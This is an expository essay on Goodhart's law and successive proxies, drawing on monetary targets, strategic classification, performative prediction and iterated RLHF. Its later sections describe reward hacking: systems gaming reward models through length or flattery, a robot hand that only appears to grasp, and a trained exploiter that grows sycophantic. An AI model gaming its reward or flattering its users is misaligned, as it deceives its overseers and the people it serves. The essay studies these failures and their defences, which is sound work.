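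The proposition shows only that such a series is possible. The programs in the proof are written to idle past the time limit, and real updates need not follow this pattern. The check also never changes, so this is repeated approval by one proxy rather than a sequence of replacements. Still, the proposition shows that a series can fail to be an improvement overall even when a reliable check approves every step, so approval at each step is not enough to establish convergence.

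Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit. A longer test after the second update would show that the true score had fallen from 10 to 8. However, the same construction works against any fixed limit if the programs idle for longer. Moser and colleagues don't know how fast the loss could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

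They also prove that no fully automated check can accept every real improvement and nothing else, because someone could write an update that is good if the check rejects it and bad if the check accepts it. These impossibility proofs don't cover a check that consults a person, though the person could still judge wrongly.

### From money-supply targets to inflation targets

Central banks have gone through a sequence of proxies and ended up aiming at something close to the goal itself. They raise or lower interest rates to keep inflation under control, but prices respond slowly. So in the 1970s, many guided policy by an intermediate target, which the economist Peter Ireland (2013) defines as a variable that is related to the goals but responds to policy sooner. They usually chose the growth of the money supply, meaning cash plus some kinds of bank deposits.

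*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett tested whether money predicted British output and prices, and found a fairly stable relationship. Goodhart formulated his law after such relationships collapsed.

*British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) gives a junior Bank of England economist's view of what followed. In 1976 the government published its first target for broad money, which includes most bank deposits. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced targets for several years ahead, falling from 7–11% annual growth to 4–8%. Broad money kept overshooting them. The government had abolished controls on moving money abroad in 1979, so banks could avoid lending limits by arranging loans offshore.

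In 1977 the Bank had already proposed adding a second target, for M1, a narrower definition of money that had behaved more predictably. A Treasury official objected that this would give the Bank more say over interest rates, and the government did not adopt it. A target for M1 might not have lasted anyway. The Bank's equations for M1 broke down once banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and a colleague of Hotson's who updated them in 1982 found them "useless for policy".

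*Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (Bernanke, 2006) traces a similar sequence in the United States. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began setting growth ranges for M1 in the mid-1970s, just as M1's link with the economy began to break down. It dropped those targets in 1987 and paid more attention to M2, which also counts savings accounts. In the early 1990s M2 grew so slowly that one of the Fed's models would have predicted falling prices without manual adjustment. The Fed stopped setting ranges for M2 after a legal requirement to report them lapsed in 2000.

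Successive proxies can fail just because the world changes. Each new definition of money failed, as the treadmill view predicts, but not mainly because somebody gamed it. Bernanke blames deregulation and new kinds of bank account. He doubts that Goodhart's law explains much of the American experience, because the Fed hardly used these relationships to steer the economy, except perhaps between 1979 and 1982.

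Britain next tried the exchange rate. From 1987 the government kept the pound close to the German mark, and in 1990 it joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which held currencies within agreed bands. In the March 1992 Budget, the Chancellor still kept a target range of 0–4% for growth in the narrowest measure of money (Hansard, 1992). The pound was forced out of the mechanism that September, and in October the government announced a target for inflation itself. Only New Zealand and Canada had done so earlier, according to *Bringing inflation under control*. In 1997 the Bank gained the power to set interest rates independently.

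In *Finding new objectives, seeking new instruments* (2024), the economist David Cobham judges that Britain came far closer to its inflation target in the following decade than it had to its money or exchange-rate targets. Monetary Frameworks, a project that classifies countries' policies, records that Britain mostly met its targets from 1997 to 2023, with overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021. Meeting an inflation target also means more than meeting a money target, because a country can meet a money target while inflation stays high.

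Mishkin (2001), in *Monetary Policy*, explains that inflation targeting didn't fail in the same way because it doesn't need a stable link between money and prices. The central bank can use any information that helps it forecast inflation, and if one indicator stops working, it can rely on others without changing the target.

The change of target may still explain only part of the improvement. Cobham cites strong evidence that adopting an inflation target doesn't by itself improve a country's inflation. Mishkin concludes that countries with inflation targets had lower inflation than they would have had otherwise, but no lower than some industrial countries achieved by other means. The United States kept inflation low without an explicit target. Germany and Switzerland succeeded with money targets, which they used mainly to explain their long-run plans. Germany's central bank missed its target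 ranges about half the time, so it can hardly have been maximising its proxy.

Inflation targeting worked partly because the goal could be measured. A price index is a proxy for the cost of living, but a much closer one than the money supply. Statisticians publish it every month, so a central bank that lets inflation rise can't hide it for long. The conditions for convergence also held unusually well, because inflation usually changes little between monthly meetings and the government can revise the target.

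But Britain could measure inflation in 1976 too, and it chose to target money instead, because money seemed to give an earlier signal and officials wanted a rule that would restrain politicians. Hotson describes the targets as a device to "shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". Goodhart favoured money targets at the time because he thought they might counter politicians' habit of delaying interest-rate rises. So a measurable goal was not enough, and central banks also had to learn to act on forecasts of inflation, while governments had to let them raise rates when forecasts justified it.

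People also want more from a central bank than control of inflation. Cobham describes how, before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Bank of England treated financial stability as secondary, and many economists believed that stable prices would ensure it. British house prices surged repeatedly, with peaks in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2007. The Bank's rate-setting committee discussed the early surges but decided against raising rates to restrain them.

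This neglect resembles what happens to attributes outside the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the inflation target may not have caused it. A 2010 paper by Bank economists found that low interest rates had contributed only modestly to the rise in house prices, and the United States, which had no inflation target at the time, also had a housing boom and a crisis. After the crisis, the Bank gained a separate committee that can limit risky mortgages, and from 2013 the government asked the Bank to explain how it weighed inflation against stable output. Cobham would go further and openly adopt several goals, with price stability still first. However, financial stability is much harder to inspect than inflation because banks can look sound until shortly before they fail.

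## Learning from how the last proxy was gamed

People who can't inspect a quality directly may still see its results later, as when a bank that can't observe an applicant's reliability learns whether the loan was repaid. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* that such results can turn gaming into useful evidence. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person choosing the next proxy must already know what matters most, whereas Bechavod and colleagues let the designer start without that knowledge and learn it from how people respond to a flawed rule.

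### School grades and parents' cars

Their example is a university that wants applicants who will do well in their degrees. Its records show that students with better school grades did better at university, and so did students whose parents drove an expensive car to the visit day. Suppose good grades lead to success, while the car only reflects other advantages. If every applicant's grade score equals their car score, on a scale from 0 to 10, a rule that counts only grades makes the same predictions as one that counts only cars, so no amount of past data can show which one matters.

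The two rules lead to different outcomes once applicants respond to them. Suppose the university gives grades 30% of the weight and cars 70%, and a student's result at university always equals their grade score. An applicant with 5 on both rents a better car, which raises the car score to 9. The rule predicts a result of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8, but the student gets 5, the same as a student with equal grades who kept the old car. When the university refits its rule, it finds that the extra car points didn't come with better results, so it gives cars less weight. If it had rewarded grades, applicants would have studied harder and got better results, which would have confirmed the weight on grades.

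The breakdown of a correlation under Goodhart's law is a loss, but it also serves as an experiment for whoever sets the next rule. If a proxy stays correlated with the outcome when people deliberately change the proxy, the correlation is more likely to be causal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response to a rule an improvement, rather than gaming, if it raises the outcome.

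### The algorithm and its guarantee

Bechavod and colleagues turn this into a procedure with four steps:

1. The university posts a rule, which gives each feature a weight.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and spends a limited budget on the feature that brings the most points for its cost.
3. The university observes how each student does.
4. After $n$ applicants, it refits the weights to everything it has seen so far, choosing those with the smallest total squared error, and posts the new rule.

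The applicants are trying to raise their scores, not to help. If a point on grades is twice as hard to gain as a point on cars, they rent cars as long as cars carry more than half the weight of grades, and they study once the weight falls below that.

The university learns only about features that people change. Suppose a third feature, the parents' watch, also matches grades exactly, and applicants have only changed their grades. The university can work out the right weight for grades, but a rule that adds five points for the car and subtracts five for the watch fits the records as well as the right rule does. If the university posted that rule, next year's applicants would rent cars to raise their scores.

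The main result, Theorem 5.2, says how close the final weights $\hat w$ come to the true weights $w^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_2 \le \frac{K\sqrt{2dT\log(8d/\delta)}}{\lambda n}.$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. $T$ is the total number of applicants, $n$ is the number in each round, and $d$ is the number of features. $K$ and $\lambda$ depend on the setting, and $\lambda$ gets smaller when people's changes to different features are closely correlated. The theorem requires at least $d$ rounds, enough applicants in each round, and a special rule for choosing between equally good fits.

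The final rule is probably close to the true one if each round contains many applicants. Refitting more often weakens the guarantee, because people may change some features in only a few rounds, and short rounds then provide little evidence about those features. The best choice is about as many rounds as there are features. With that choice, the bound halves when the number of applicants quadruples and roughly triples when the number of features doubles, if $K$ and $\lambda$ stay the same.

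Within the model, the proxies converge on the intended goal. Once the weights are right, an applicant who seeks the highest score also makes the change that most improves their results. This takes a limited number of rounds, although applicants may waste one round on each useless feature.

### A loop that never tests the second feature

Refitting can also get stuck. In Example 5.1, a point on the first feature raises the outcome by 1, and a point on the second raises it by 2. Everybody starts at zero on both and can add one point to either. The table follows two versions of the procedure from the same starting rule.

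| Round | Weights, smallest fit | Outcome | Weights, with tie-breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |

In round 1 the first feature carries more weight, so everybody raises it. The resulting data show that it is worth 1 but are consistent with any weight on the second. A common way to break such a tie is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which sets the second to zero. Nobody then has a reason to raise the second feature, and the same thing happens in every later round. The rule correctly predicts the outcome of 1, so refitting finds no error to correct. People could have achieved 2, so the gap stays at 1 permanently, even though nobody is gaming the rule.

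Bechavod and colleagues end the loop by adding a large weight in a direction the data haven't covered. Here that direction is the second feature, which nobody has varied yet, so the new rule still fits every past observation. In round 2 the rule predicts 5 but people achieve 2, and refitting the rule then recovers both true weights.

The drawback is that the rule may be badly wrong for a round. If the untested feature were the car, a whole year of applicants would rent cars. Bechavod and colleagues reject the simpler plan of testing one feature at a time, because a bank wouldn't want to ignore most of what it knows about a customer just to learn. But the extra weight they put on the untested feature has to be large enough to outweigh the known features, so for that round their method steers applicants much as testing that feature alone would.

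### What the university has to be able to see

The guarantee assumes that the university sees the true outcome for every applicant after each round. It also assumes that people can change features separately. If a tutor always improves an applicant's grades and personal statement together, the university can't tell from later results which of the two helped. The model also assumes that changing one feature never alters another, but a real student who studies harder to raise their grades may also earn a better reference.

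The changes must be real, too. Renting a better car counts, because the applicant does arrive in it. Bechavod and colleagues say that deceitful changes would not reveal the meaningful features, because faking a feature never affects the outcome, even if the feature itself does. If many applicants forge their transcripts, grades stop predicting success, and the university reduces the weight on grades even though studying still helps. Volkswagen's test software was also this kind of deceit.

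In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) also treat a sequence of rules as a series of experiments. They distinguish three aims: predicting outcomes accurately, encouraging people to improve them, and recovering the true weights. Both papers assume that outcomes depend on features in a fixed, linear way.

### When repeated retraining settles

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when people keep fitting a new rule to the data that the last rule produced.

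Suppose an app forecasts how many minutes slower than usual a road will be. If it forecasts zero, drivers crowd onto the road and the delay is 10 minutes. Each minute of forecast delay keeps some drivers away and cuts the actual delay by $e$ minutes. The app uses each day's delay as the next day's forecast, so each forecast is 10 minus $e$ times the previous one.

| $e$ | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
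|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 | settles at 6.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | alternates |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 | −5 | 17.5 | −16.25 | 34.38 | diverges |

All three cases have a resting value, $10/(1+e)$, and each round multiplies the distance from it by $e$. With $e=1.5$ the resting value is 4, and an app that forecast exactly 4 would be right every day. But any small error would grow, so retraining never reaches 4.

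Theorem 3.5 gives the general condition. Retraining settles on a single rule from any starting point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes as the data or the rule change. In the traffic example, with squared errors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is $e$, so the condition is $e<1$.

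Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, though it doesn't always. They simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people. In the simulation, people could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would default. Only the weakest response they tested had $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma/\beta$. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large ones. So retraining can settle even when people respond only by gaming, if they respond weakly enough to each change of rule.

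Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make retraining settle even when the response is strong by fitting each rule to all past rounds instead of only the latest. With $e=1.5$, the forecasts run 0, 10, 2.5, 3.75, 3.91 and approach 4. Their theorem allows any response, even one that jumps suddenly. Wisconsin schools, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and students just below it graduate more often than those just above. A single stable rule may not exist in such cases, but choosing at random among the rules fitted so far gets closer to stable on average as the rounds continue.

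Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, which makes the traffic rule $(10 - e \times \text{current})/(1+\delta)$. The forecast settles whenever $e<1+\delta$. With $e=1.5$ and $\delta=1$, the penalty stabilizes the forecast at 2.86, which is half the actual delay of 5.71.

Hardt also shows how to learn directly from the failure. Without the penalty, the forecasts 0, 10 and −5 change by 10 and then by −15. The app can calculate $e$ from the ratio of these changes, −1.5, and jump straight to 4 after two refits. This works only while drivers respond the same way each time, because the ratio doesn't give $e$ if $e$ changes between rounds.

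### A stable rule can be the worst one

A stable rule fits the data it produces, so refitting returns the same rule. Another rule might still do better on the data it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable rule and the best rule are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when people respond weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too large to be useful. In its example, if $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining reliably converges to the worst rule available.

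The same mathematics applies to a hypothetical bus service. If the operator runs $\theta$ buses an hour, demand is $z=0.75\theta$ and the net benefit is $\theta z-\theta^2/2$. At the maximum of ten buses an hour, demand is 7.5 and the benefit is 25. Treating that demand as fixed, the operator calculates that cutting service to 7.5 buses would raise the benefit to 28.1. But passengers respond to the cut, so demand falls to 5.6 and the benefit drops to 14.1. The new demand seems to justify another cut, and repeating the process drives both the number of buses and the benefit to zero.

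The best rule in this theory is the one with the lowest loss, which may not be what anybody wants. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which forecasting an event makes it more likely. With figures chosen for illustration, the stable forecast is 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. A bank could similarly reduce its prediction errors by charging risky borrowers so much that they default. Prediction error is therefore another proxy that can improve while results on the intended goal get worse.

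### Delayed outcomes

Having to wait for outcomes slows learning from gaming but doesn't prevent it. If a degree takes four years and the university needs a separate round for each of ten features, the process might take forty years, and the true weights may have changed by then.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies delayed outcomes in a related prediction problem that doesn't involve gaming. If outcomes arrive up to $n$ rounds late, $n$ copies of the learning method take turns, and the original guarantee applies to each copy. The bound on the total extra loss grows with the cube root of the delay, so a delay of eight rounds doubles it. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, outcomes arrive after the last decision and are therefore useless.

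People may also be slow to respond. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining still converges near an optimal rule, even if some groups adapt faster than others. Slow responses can even help forecasts converge. If drivers act on the average of today's forecast and yesterday's belief, the forecasts with $e=1.5$ run 0, 10, 2.5, 4.4 and settle at 4. But a university that refits before applicants have noticed the new weights will keep a useless feature, because nobody has started gaming it yet.

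### Missing outcomes

Missing outcomes do more damage. A university never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on data from accepted people can produce a rule as far from the right one as the range of possible rules allows.

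In their example, every applicant would repay, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the rule. One feature is +1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The bank can choose only how much weight to give a high value in an applicant's favour, from zero to some maximum. With complete data, it would choose zero and accept everybody. But if it starts with any positive weight, it accepts only the 10%, sees them all repay, and raises the weight to the maximum. If the maximum is 3, it then estimates that the rejected applicants have a 5% chance of repaying, and it never collects the evidence that would correct this estimate.

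Valdrighi and colleagues handle the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by assuming the worst within a plausible range for each person's chance of repaying. Retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable rule it would have reached with complete data, though the rule may keep changing. The bound is tighter when the bank rejects fewer people or knows more about them. In a simulated lending market, this method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome visible, but it doesn't identify which features cause repayment.

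### Falsified outcomes

Refitting may drop a feature that matters when people fake it. If they fake the outcome instead, refitting may keep a feature that doesn't matter. For example, if families who could afford expensive cars could also buy good degree results, cars would appear to lead to success in the university's records, and each refit would give the same result.

Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, adapt repeated retraining to data in which an adversary has corrupted a fixed fraction of the records. They estimate the average in a way that a limited number of false records can't distort too much. However, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that limiting the number of cheats doesn't protect every method. With one existing method, a single person who misreports their preferences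 can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

Falsified records are especially hard to handle when they look ordinary, because standard robust methods give less weight to extreme errors, which a careful cheat avoids. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) tests this on fixed data with no retraining. At 60% contamination, both ordinary squared-error fitting and a standard robust alternative had an error of about 0.76 on clean test data. Fitting only a small audited sample had an error of about 0.37.

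## Retraining a reward model on the outputs it produced

A bank or university that refits its rule rarely knows how well the best possible rule would perform, so its records can't show how much closer refitting has brought it to that rule. Researchers who train language models can run a similar process on a small scale with a target they can measure. They use a large model in place of the people whose approval the system is supposed to earn, and check how it rates the system's outputs throughout training.

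### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The reward model is the proxy and the training algorithm is the optimiser.

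If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{r_2-r_1}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

People compared only answers written before the training. Suppose the longer ones were usually more informative, so the reward model learned to favour length. The system then writes far longer answers than anyone compared, and their scores keep rising after they have become tedious. This is an extremal failure, and researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for the stage at which the score still rises while the target falls. Developers usually try to limit it by penalising the system for moving away from the starting model. They measure the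 distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models would write every answer with the same probability.

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole process. The trained system writes new pairs of answers, people reject the long-winded ones, and the next reward model learns that length helps only up to a point. In each round, the replacement proxy learns from answers that exploited the previous one.

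### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much such rounds should help. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained language models to score well on those, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, roughly following

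$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline set in later.

Now suppose the system covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the sum is

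$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The table works this out for $a=1$, $b=0.3$ and $d=10$.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.59 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 9.33 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds, such as going from one to two, adds about 2.08 to the score. Going from seven to eight adds only 0.40. The formula puts no ceiling on the score, so it predicts neither convergence nor a plateau.

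The formula can't hold for every number of rounds. With more than ten rounds in this example, each round covers a distance below 1, where the logarithm is negative and the penalty for overoptimisation becomes a bonus. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, but they don't know what it is. They also assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and they leave both assumptions for others to test.

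More rounds of retraining do not reduce regressional error, because each new reward model is noisy too. Gao and colleagues think $a$ already reflects this error, and they attribute $b$ mainly to extremal failures, which fresh comparisons can correct. The formula does not cover adversarial gaming. The systems they tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the pattern may break down for systems that can.

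### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining instead of extrapolating from one. They trained a language model of 410 million parameters, using reward models of 70 million and, in some experiments, 160 million. A gold model of 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each round, the latest version of the language model generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, they used the gold model to pick the better answer in each pair, and training ran for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four. During training, they compared the reward model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 instructions that the language model had not seen.

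They varied three design choices:

- **Data.** The new reward model could learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of fixed size drawn from every round.
- **Reward.** The system could optimise the latest reward model or a combination of all of them, made by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters.
- **Starting point.** Each round could start from the original system, from the latest version, or from a blend of earlier versions.

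In the first round, systems that moved far from their starting point ended up with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, with every round restarting from the original system, gold scores stayed positive at the same distance, whichever data the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold model's, and the gold score rose, which it did not do in the series of approved self-updates.

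Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Average scores did not show all of this overoptimisation. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of scores, they found that the two models' scores still diverged late in each round, though fastest in the first round.

Keeping all past comparisons worked best. With the smaller reward models, combining several was little better than using only the latest. With the larger ones, by round four, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as keeping all past comparisons.

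Keeping the comparisons from every round may help partly because it gives the reward model more data. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and a single round here supplied 1,000. But fresh comparisons help even when their number doesn't grow, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 did much better than the first one, which was also trained on 1,000.

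Results depended heavily on which version of the system each round started from. Systems that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Long training had made their answers less varied, which left later training less to choose from. Starting from a blend steadily improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs. So a better proxy doesn't necessarily undo what the optimiser learned from a worse one. Developers can return to a saved copy of the original system, an option schools don't have once teachers have learned what to drill.

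Over four rounds, the result looks like a plateau, but it could also be slow convergence, and a system this small may have been running out of better answers to give. Theory doesn't resolve the question. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under a certain condition, but Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition doesn't generally hold here, because a small change to the reward model can produce a very different system.

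### Several reward models at once

The gold model's labels are consistent within and across rounds, and researchers can collect as many as they like. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human labellers agree with one another only about 60% to 75% of the time. To imitate this disagreement, they reversed a random 25% of a gold model's choices, then trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

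Suppose all five give an honest answer a score of 5. Four wrongly give a trick answer 9, and the fifth gives it 3. The trick answer still wins on average, with 7.8. Taking the lowest score puts the honest answer ahead by 5 to 3. A third rule penalises disagreement by subtracting half the variance from the average. The trick answer's variance is 5.76, so it gets 4.92, just below the honest answer's 5.

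Coste and colleagues first used these rules to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. To avoid overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

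This works only while the ensemble's members make different mistakes. If all five models score the trick 9, the average and the minimum are both 9, the variance is zero, and every rule selects the trick. The five models in this study shared their original training and their labels, so a mistake in either could affect all of them.

### When the judges share the blind spot

Random mistakes by labellers shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores without reversing their order. Suppose people always prefer a candid answer to a flattering one but press the wrong button 25% of the time. The candid answer wins 75% of comparisons and leads by 1.1 points. Now suppose people press the right button but prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, although candour would serve them better. The flattering answer then leads by 0.41 points, and more comparisons won't remove that lead because they reflect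 the same preference.

Repeated rounds would then bring the reward model closer to the judges' preferences without bringing the system closer to the target. An experiment that used these judges as its gold standard would appear to show convergence. The system could also move further from the target with each round, because once it had learned to flatter, it would write few candid answers for anyone to choose.

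Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the judges' choices and what people actually want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only *appeared* to grasp a ball. A second camera might have helped, but more labels from the same viewpoint would not have. Finding this kind of flaw takes information the judges didn't have. The role of an audit measure is to provide it, for example by recording what happened after someone followed a model's advice.

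### Correct labels may not be enough

Retraining on accurate judgements doesn't guarantee progress if the reward model is too simple to learn them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the system finds poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error.

They showed this in a simulation where the true value of every action was known and had a single peak. A small reward model learned from the 50 most recent examples, and the system responded to each update. The system first moved towards the peak, then drifted away. Drift was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true values. Larger reward models could improve the result substantially, which fits the gains Wolf and colleagues saw when they increased model size.

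Gauthier and colleagues argue that the system goes wrong because it treats the current reward model as permanent. Their correction makes it look ahead. If $r$ is an answer's score and $U$ its true value, they add to the score a term proportional to

$$-(r-U)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how far retraining on that answer would move its score. An overrated answer loses points before the system has exploited it, and an underrated one gains some.

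Nobody knows $U$ in practice, so another version uses the change in the reward model's scores when it is updated. In its simplest form, an answer whose score falls from 9 to 7 after an update receives a penalty proportional to 2.

They tested both versions on a language model with a billion parameters, with another model as the judge. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, the version with access to the judge's preferences beat ordinary iterated training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Looking ahead may reduce the damage, but most of the benefit seems to depend on knowledge that developers lack.

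### Preferences that form a circle

Sometimes the system can't converge because the judges' combined preferences form a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks answers concise, friendly, thorough, from best to worst. A second ranks them friendly, thorough, concise, and a third ranks them thorough, concise, friendly. Two of the three judges then prefer concise answers to friendly ones, two prefer friendly to thorough, and two prefer thorough to concise.

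Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when developers train on such preferences repeatedly. Their method adjusts the system directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. If each style beats the next with probability $\frac12+c$, an equal mixture of the three is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{c^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of each update and $\lambda$ is the share of compared answers that come from the latest system. Each update also keeps the new system close to a reference model, and $\alpha$ measures how closely that reference follows the latest system, from 0 (the reference is fixed) to 1 (the reference is the latest system).

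For the three readers, $c$ is 1/6. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all the answers come from the latest system, the mixture becomes unstable once $\beta$ exceeds 9, and the system shifts from one style to another without settling. Taking half the answers from a fixed source raises the threshold to 18. If the reference always follows the latest version, no setting of the other two parameters prevents the oscillation.

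This is a real cycle, but it involves no gaming. No style is best by majority vote, so the gap between the proxy and the goal isn't well defined until someone decides how to weigh the readers' wishes. If preferences are consistent and the reference always follows the latest version, the same loop instead ends with the system giving the top-ranked answer every time, which is a poor result for people who wanted variety.

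Chen and colleagues also simulated the process with preferences built from ratings of real answers. They found 118 cases with circular preferences and 4,924 with a strong, consistent order. They built the preferences by comparing each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, so circular cases may be rarer or more common in practice.

### Updating the reward model during training

Some recent methods update the reward model during a round of training. *Cooper* (2025) does this while a language model learns to solve mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward jumped almost to its maximum of 1. With continual updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Updating prevented the drop but hardly improved on the accuracy reached before it, so the result resembles a plateau.

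The same idea has worked with less new information. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the reward model to suit the current system's answers without collecting more labels, and reaches a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small, frequent updates to the reward model using information from the system being trained. *CoRe* (2026), which applies co-training to video generation, attributes the failure of fixed reward models mainly to a lack of supervision on the unusual outputs that optimisation creates, rather than to general inaccuracy. Rewards based on rubrics can change in the same way. In *EvoRS* (2026), gaming in writing tasks stayed lower when the reward system learned from the model's own outputs than under fixed or changing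 rubrics.

Developers can also look for ways to trick a reward model before the model being trained learns them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains an attacking model to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. Developers can then use those answers as examples of what not to reward. As with an ensemble, the search will tend to miss tricks that fool both reward models.

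*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested systems trained on reward models hardened by attacks. A language model judge preferred their answers to those of systems trained on an ordinary reward model, and they stayed closer to their starting point. Stronger hardening worked only about as well as medium hardening.

Blocking exploits one at a time would take less work if they had something in common. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a "Hacker" to exploit a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from that model's internal activity. The Auditor then reduced the reward for suspicious answers. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others, which suggests that one defence can cover exploits its designers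 never saw. However, the Hacker's behaviour also spread between tasks. When trained to cheat at coding, it became more sycophantic as well, although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a system and its evaluator both adapt, they can settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them.

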